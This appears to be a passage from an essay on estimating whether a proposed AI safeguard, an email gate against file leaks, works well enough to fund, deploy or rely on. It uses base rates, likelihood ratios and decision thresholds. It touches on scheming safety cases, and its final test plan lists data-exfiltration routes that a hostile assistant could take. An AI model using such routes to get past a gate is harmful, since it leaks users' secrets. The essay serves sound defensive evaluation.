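The next table keeps the same ratios and changes only the starting probability.

| Starting probability | Where it might come from | Before the adaptive attack | After surviving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | A pessimist's guess | 6% | 39% |
| 6% | Image defenses: 2 of 32 unbroken | 30% | 81% |
| 10% | The assumption used above | 41% | 87.5% |
| 30% | An optimist's guess for rules enforced outside the model | 73% | 96% |
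| 52% | NIST entries: 36 of 69 not known to be broken | 87% | 99% |

The starting probability and the strength of the adaptive attack matter most. If the attack was weak and its ratio should be 2 instead of 10, the final figure in the main example drops from 87.5 to 58 percent. The scenarios hardly matter, since raising their ratio from 1.05 to 1.2 only moves the 41 percent figure to 44 percent.

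The starting probability depends on the reference class, the group of earlier proposals that the reviewer compares the new one with. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every major interpretation of probability faces the same problem: an event can belong to many classes, and its probability changes with the class chosen. The email gate, for example, is a published AI defense, access-control software and a first version. Its proposer will want to compare it with encryption methods, and a critic will compare it with image defenses. *The Outside View isn’t magic* calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis".

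Neither class fits the gate well. Image defenses faced attackers who could follow a gradient, and the encryption entries were fully specified designs, mostly by specialists. *Multitudinous outside views*, by an experienced forecaster, recommends considering several classes instead of searching for the right one. A reviewer can name two or three before reading the proposal closely, so the proposer's account doesn't influence the choice, and then report the whole range. For the gate, that range is 30 to 87 percent before the adaptive attack and 81 to 99 percent after it. Because the test narrows the range, people who can't agree on a class should find it easier to agree on running the test.

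### How the arithmetic goes wrong

Multiplying ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose the proof would expose half of unsound designs and the attack on paper would expose two-thirds. If the two are independent, one unsound design in six gets past both, for a combined ratio of 6. But if the outside attackers read the proof first and accepted its assumptions, they may have caught no unsound designs that the proof missed, or the proof may have exposed none that they missed. In the second case, one unsound design in three gets past both, so the combined ratio is 3 and the probability that the invented proposal is sound is 26 percent instead of 41.

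Evidence from a single author is especially likely to overlap. An author who wrongly believes that staff label files correctly will assume correct labels when writing scenarios, proving a theorem and attacking the gate. A reviewer should treat all three results as one piece of evidence.

Results within a single test can also depend on each other. If an attacker tries a hundred emails, adjusting each one after seeing what happened to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires a different team, or at least a new run that shares nothing with the first. Prompts in a fixed list are also less independent than they look, because people often write many variations on a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur's method treats 520 prompts as equivalent to about 150 independent ones.

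Reviewers can also count evidence twice through the reference class. Most of the image defenses in the table already had working code and good results from their authors, and had been accepted at a conference. If a new defense starts at 6 percent because of their record, it shouldn't get extra credit for having the same things.

Results don't automatically carry over to a revised design. Bernstein rightly treats substantially changed entries as new systems. Researchers demonstrated an attack on a 2019 revision of the signature method qTESLA, for example, that did not work on the 2017 original. If the email gate's author changes how the gate reads labels after the adaptive attack, the reviewer should remove the factor of 10 until somebody attacks the new version. If the attack had succeeded, the probability that the original claim was true would have dropped to almost zero, however good the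 proof looked.

Some experts prefer not to use numbers. The outside reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* considered likelihood ratios but did not report any, because the inputs were highly subjective and the evidence overlapped. Instead, they used five grades ranging from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate confirmation that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacked such stealth in real use. The two reviewers who graded the evidence found the process valuable but its outputs "not directly useful".

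That criticism is fair when someone reports 87.5 percent as a finding. But a person who refuses to estimate still has to accept or reject the design. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that risk managers usually work with imprecise, contested probabilities, and have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options. If an estimate is given as a range with its assumptions stated, others can correct it.

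### From a probability to a decision

Let *p* be the probability that the design works, *B* the gain if it does and *L* the loss if it fails. Relying on it is worthwhile on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *B*).

Doctors use the same formula to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits it to Pauker and Kassirer. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives an example at each extreme. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. They want to be almost certain that a suspicious spot on a lung is cancer before giving chemotherapy.

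As a mild case, suppose a company already runs an email assistant and is considering adding the gate. If the gate works, it prevents $60,000 of leaks a year. If it doesn't, the company wastes $15,000 on maintenance and blocked mail but is otherwise no worse off. The threshold for the probability that the gate works is therefore 15/(15 + 60), or 20 percent. The invented proposal passes, at 41 percent, even without the adaptive attack.

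Now suppose the company would let the assistant handle merger documents only because of the gate. The assistant would save $200,000 of staff time, but a failure would cost $20 million. The threshold is 20/(20 + 0.2), or 99 percent, so the same gate, at 87.5 percent, falls short. *L* changed because the gate is now the company's reason for taking a risk it would otherwise avoid.

The rule is to rely on the design only if the odds exceed *L*/*B*, which is 100 to 1 for the merger documents. Surviving one strong adaptive attack raised the gate's odds to 7 to 1. Surviving a second attack, equally strong and completely independent, would raise them to 70 to 1, which is still too low. Surviving a third would raise them to 700 to 1, but only if the three teams had no blind spots in common, and nobody could be very sure of that.

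A safety case that has to meet such a high standard needs extremely reliable parts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to hold. They needed about 99.3 percent confidence in each part to reach 95 percent confidence in the conclusion. By the same arithmetic, 99 percent confidence in the conclusion would require nearly 99.9 percent in each part. They note that several different arguments for the same claim might ease the problem.

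A very small calculated risk doesn't settle the matter either, because the argument behind the calculation may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that an expert's figure is the probability of disaster if the expert's argument is correct. Suppose the chance of a leak is one in a million if a proof's assumptions hold and one in ten if they don't, and there is a 1 percent chance that they don't. The overall chance of a leak is then about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

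Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the loss. If *p* is the chance that the gate has no hole, *L* should allow for the chance that nobody ever finds the hole. *L* should be the full loss from a leak if *p* is the chance that no file leaks this year, because *p* then already includes the chance that nobody finds the hole.

### A bar for each sense of trust

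*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building safety cases, makes the required confidence depend on the claim and the decision. By the same principle, each sense of trust requires its own level of confidence. The figures below assume that a working gate would be worth $500,000 in total to everyone who might use it. A funder pays for a test or a prototype whether or not the gate works, so the confidence needed to justify the spending is roughly the cost divided by $500,000.

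| Decision | Minimum probability | What else to ask for | The invented proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss it | None | A claim that could be false, and something new | Passes |
| Fund a $10,000 test | 2% | A result that would change somebody's decision | Passes at the start |
| Build a $100,000 prototype | 20% | Fully specified parts, and no serious counterexample left unanswered | Just fails at 19%; passes at 41% after the attack on paper |
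| Deploy it as one safeguard among several | *L*/(*L* + *B*), counting only the harm it adds: 20% in the mild case | An adaptive attack, the rate at which it blocks legitimate work, and evidence that it doesn't miss the same attacks as the other safeguards | Passes at 41%, but the company should test it |
| Rely on it alone | *L*/(*L* + *B*), counting the whole loss: 99% for the merger documents | Several independent adaptive attacks, a check of every assumption, and a plan for replacing it | Fails at 87.5% |

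In the mild case, the gate meets the bar once it has survived the attack on paper, but an adaptive attack is still worth asking for if its result could change the decision. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two thresholds that doctors use in a similar way. Below the lower one, they neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, they treat without further tests. Between the two, a test is worthwhile because its result could change what they do.

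The gate is in that middle range. At 41 percent, deploying it untested is worth about 0.41 × $60,000 − 0.59 × $15,000, or roughly $16,000 a year. A strong adaptive attack would expose nine out of ten unsound gates before deployment, which raises the expected value to about $24,000. The company should therefore pay up to about $8,000 for the attack, and an automated one may cost far less.

### When asking for evidence costs too much

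Every demand for evidence delays the protection a useful safeguard would provide. To measure this trade-off in medicine, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, weighed the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones. The usual American standard allows a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. In the working-paper version, the best figure for pancreatic cancer, which is often fatal and had no existing therapy, was 27.9 percent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best figure was below 2.5 percent. A single standard of proof for every AI safeguard would probably also be too strict for some and too lax for others.

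People can also demand evidence in bad faith. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. They distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it, such as requirements to register models, document risks and report incidents. They argue that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone the first kind, but is a reason to adopt the second kind sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. By that reasoning, an official could now require companies to report attacks on their agents, but would need much better evidence before making every company install a particular gate.

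In the mild case, waiting for the test is worthwhile only if it takes no more than four months. After that, the company loses more of the first year's benefit by waiting than it gains from the result. It can instead install the gate at once, have someone attack it while it is in use, and remove it if it fails. This works because a bad gate does little harm in this case, as long as nobody relies on it to justify giving the assistant more access.

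The argument about delay is much weaker when a safeguard is the reason for taking a new risk. Keeping the assistant away from merger documents for another six months costs the company $100,000 of staff time, far less than the $20 million it could lose. Similarly, Barnett and Thiergart would stop development of a high-risk AI system if the developer relied on tests to show it was safe but could not justify the assumptions behind them. So an official who hears that demands for evidence are holding up a safeguard should ask what the company plans to do once the safeguard is in place.

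### The cheapest next test

A proposer can often run an informative test in a day or two, without training a model or hiring anyone. For the email gate, it might go like this:

1. Write the gate's rules as a short program that receives a proposed action and returns "allow" or "deny".
2. Make 40 synthetic files and put a unique phrase in each of the 20 that should stay secret. Have someone else label them, using whatever method the real system would use.
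3. Write a script that plays an assistant under an attacker's full control. It should copy secret text into new files, attach files to calendar invitations, and send them to approved addresses that forward their mail.
4. Count how many of the secret phrases get out.
5. Open a known hole in the gate and run the script again. If no phrase gets out this time, the script is too weak for the first result to mean much.

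Suppose this test would expose half of all unsound designs. A proposal with a 10 percent chance of being sound then has a 45 percent chance of failing, which would save everyone the work of a proof, a review and a prototype. If it passes, its chance of being sound rises only to 18 percent. The proposer should publish the script either way, so that the next attacker can build on it.

If a design needs an AI that doesn't exist yet, its proposers can start with a part that doesn't need that AI, such as Scientist AI's component for separating facts from claims.
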